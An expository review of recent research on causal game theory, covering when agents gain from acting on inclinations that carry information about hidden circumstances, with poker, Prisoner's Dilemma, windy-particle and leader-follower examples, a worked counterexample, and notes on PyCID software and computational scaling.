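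*Sequential Causal Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) proves that against fixed opponents, an agent that can take its inclination into account does at least as well as one that ignores it. This can fail if opponents know the agent has this extra information and adapt. In the earlier quantity game, for example, a firm earns 16 if it can't see its rival's output, but only 9 if it can see it and the rival exploits this.

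Their equilibrium concept therefore has two stages. Each agent first commits to a set of policies, and the agents then play the game restricted to those sets. The first-stage payoffs are the equilibrium payoffs of the restricted games, so if a restricted game has several equilibria, the analyst must also specify which one the agents expect.

### Poker and the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Maiti and Bareinboim tested counterfactual policies in Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards and one round of betting. They added body language that gives a player a hunch about the opponent's card, and the hunch is right 80% of the time. The opponent used an equilibrium strategy for ordinary Kuhn poker. The players alternated roles, so two equilibrium players would have broken even, but the player with the hunches steadily won chips. The paper shows these winnings as a curve but doesn't give a win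 rate.

The equilibrium strategy protects its user only in the game without body language. In this experiment, the opponent's policy was fixed before the leak and never adapted, so the leak was a post-policy intervention for the opponent. The experiment doesn't show how much the hunches would help against an opponent who knew about them and could bluff accordingly.

In their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, hidden circumstances affect both the players' inclinations and their payoffs. In one environment the inclinations suit the circumstances, and in the other they are systematically wrong. The table gives average payoffs per round, with the first player's payoff first. *Tit-for-tat* means copying the other player's previous action.

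| First player | Second player | Inclinations suit circumstances | Inclinations are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always defects | −1.9, −1.9 | −1.9, −1.9 |
| Tit-for-tat | Follows inclination | −3.56, −0.08 | −1.56, −4.28 |
| Always defects | Follows inclination | −2.4, 0 | 0, −8.9 |
| Follows inclination | Follows inclination | 0, 0 | −2.4, −2.4 |

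Players who ignore their inclinations face the same game in both environments, while those who follow them do very well in the first and badly in the second. In the second, a player who knows that its inclinations are wrong can do the opposite and get the payoffs of the first.

In the May 2026 report *Learning in Causal Markov Games*, Maiti and Bareinboim had an agent learn such a policy in the environment where inclinations suit the circumstances. The agent never saw the other player's inclinations. Both players first acted at random for 100,000 rounds, and the agent used the rewards to work out how the hidden inclinations affected payoffs. Over the next 10,000 rounds, its total payoff stayed near zero, while tit-for-tat lost about 35,000 against it and constant defection lost about 23,000. These totals exclude the exploration rounds. The opponents also had useful inclinations but weren't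 allowed to use them.

### Markov games and the windy particles

A *Markov game* has a state that changes from step to step depending on the agents' actions. Maiti and Bareinboim prove that the usual description of such a game can hide arbitrarily large differences in what agents get by following their inclinations. *Sequential Causal Games* gives a simple example based on matching pennies, where each player picks heads or tails. One player also receives a bonus of

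$$M\big(\mathbf{1}\{\text{action}=\text{hidden coin}\}-\tfrac12\big)$$

where the expression in braces counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. Someone who ignores the coin matches it half the time, so the bonus averages zero. If the player's inclination always matches the coin, following it yields M/2 per round, which can be as large or as negative as we like. The proof shows that such games exist, but not how common they are.

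The more realistic test uses particles in gusts of wind, which push the targets and blind the agents' sensors. In one task, three agents cooperate to cover three targets. In the other, two agents try to reach a secret goal and keep an adversary away from it. During gusts, some agents receive an extra signal pointing towards their target.

| Task | Reward without signal | Reward with signal | Gain in episodes without wind | Gain with three or more gusts |
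|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering targets | −31.93 | −24.00 | 7.06 | 8.49 |
| Reaching the secret goal | 5.86 | 26.88 | 3.09 | 29.39 |

In the first task, most of the gain appears even without wind, when the signal is switched off and both groups see the same things, so it must come from differences in what the agents learned during training. Each configuration had only one training run, so luck may also have contributed. In the second task, the gain does grow with the wind, although only nine test episodes had no gusts.

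The simulator computes the signal from the targets' true positions, so some agents have accurate information that the others lack. This is a generous way to model an inclination.

An earlier run with another training algorithm had the opposite result. The adversary learned to exploit the predictable behaviour of agents with the signal, which then did worse than agents without it. Maiti and Bareinboim suggest that their newer algorithm avoids this partly because it also trains on old experience, which slows the adversary's adaptation. The signal's benefit thus depends on how quickly opponents adapt.

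### Why a leader gained nothing

*Sequential Causal Normal Form Games* (Thumm, 2026) applied the approach to leaders and followers and found no benefit. The leader chooses whether to follow its inclination, ignore it or take it into account, and then acts. The follower sees the action and plays a best response. In some versions, the follower also sees how the leader decided, and in others sees the action with noise.

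Thumm simulated 50 random games and another 50 based on five designs meant to favour inclinations, including a Prisoner's Dilemma and several coordination games. In all 100, total welfare was exactly the same as in ordinary Stackelberg play. Leaders followed their inclinations 96% of the time, but these led to actions they would have chosen anyway. A simulation of 240 government contracts also showed no savings.

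A small change to the leader-follower game provides a counterexample to Thumm's conclusion that rational best responses are incompatible with gains from causal reasoning. In the changed game, the follower sees the leader's action, and T is worth 3 more than usual to the leader on half of all days and 3 less on the others. The leader can't tell which kind of day it is, but is inclined to play T on good days and B on bad ones.

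If the leader ignores this inclination, T is worth 2 on average and B is worth 3, so it always plays B. If it follows the inclination, it gets 2 + 3 = 5 on good days and 3 on bad ones, or 4 on average. The follower still plays its best response to each action, but its average payoff falls from 2 to 1.5. Total welfare rises from 5 to 5.5.

The papers' results differ because their assumptions about inclinations and opponents differ. In Thumm's explanation, a good inclination leads to the same action as deliberate choice, so it gives the leader no new information. In Maiti and Bareinboim's models, inclinations carry information about hidden circumstances that affect payoffs. Their poker and Prisoner's Dilemma opponents also follow fixed strategies, whereas Thumm's followers adapt to what they see.

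### Software and the size of games

PyCID, an open-source Python library for influence diagrams, can find which decision rules depend on which others, compute Nash and subgame perfect equilibria, and calculate expected payoffs after an intervention. One can analyse a given commitment by entering the leader's rule as a probability table and solving for the other agents' rules. Finding the best commitment requires either a search over the leader's rules or the linear programs described earlier.

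The number of situations an agent can distinguish often limits the size of the game more than the number of variables does. With two actions and k distinguishable situations, an agent has 2^k pure rules. Two such agents have 256 combinations if k is 4, about a million if k is 10, and about a trillion if k is 20. An exhaustive search is therefore practical for up to roughly ten situations per agent, though solving the game in parts can raise this limit.

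Thumm reports that exact solutions took 0.14 seconds with two actions per player and 12.8 seconds with five, while an approximate method took 142 seconds with 20. However, the paper's text gives a median of 0.09 seconds for exact solutions with up to five actions, so these times are only a rough guide.

Learning methods can handle larger games. The windy tasks had three agents and up to 75 steps per episode, and training for about 50,000 episodes took up to two hours on 12 processor cores. But the resulting policies are not guaranteed to be an equilibrium. Maiti and Bareinboim have an algorithm with that guarantee for small games, provided everyone's inclinations become known after each step. Its bound on the number of training episodes is the bound for ordinary Markov games multiplied by the square of the number of joint actions. Two agents with five actions each have 25 joint actions, so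 the factor is 625.

Some of the theory still relies on small worked examples. Mishra and colleagues use the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games to illustrate interventions that only some agents see, and Hammond and colleagues use the job-market game to illustrate counterfactuals. The learning experiments don't test either idea directly, because none of them keeps an intervention the same while varying which agents know about it.
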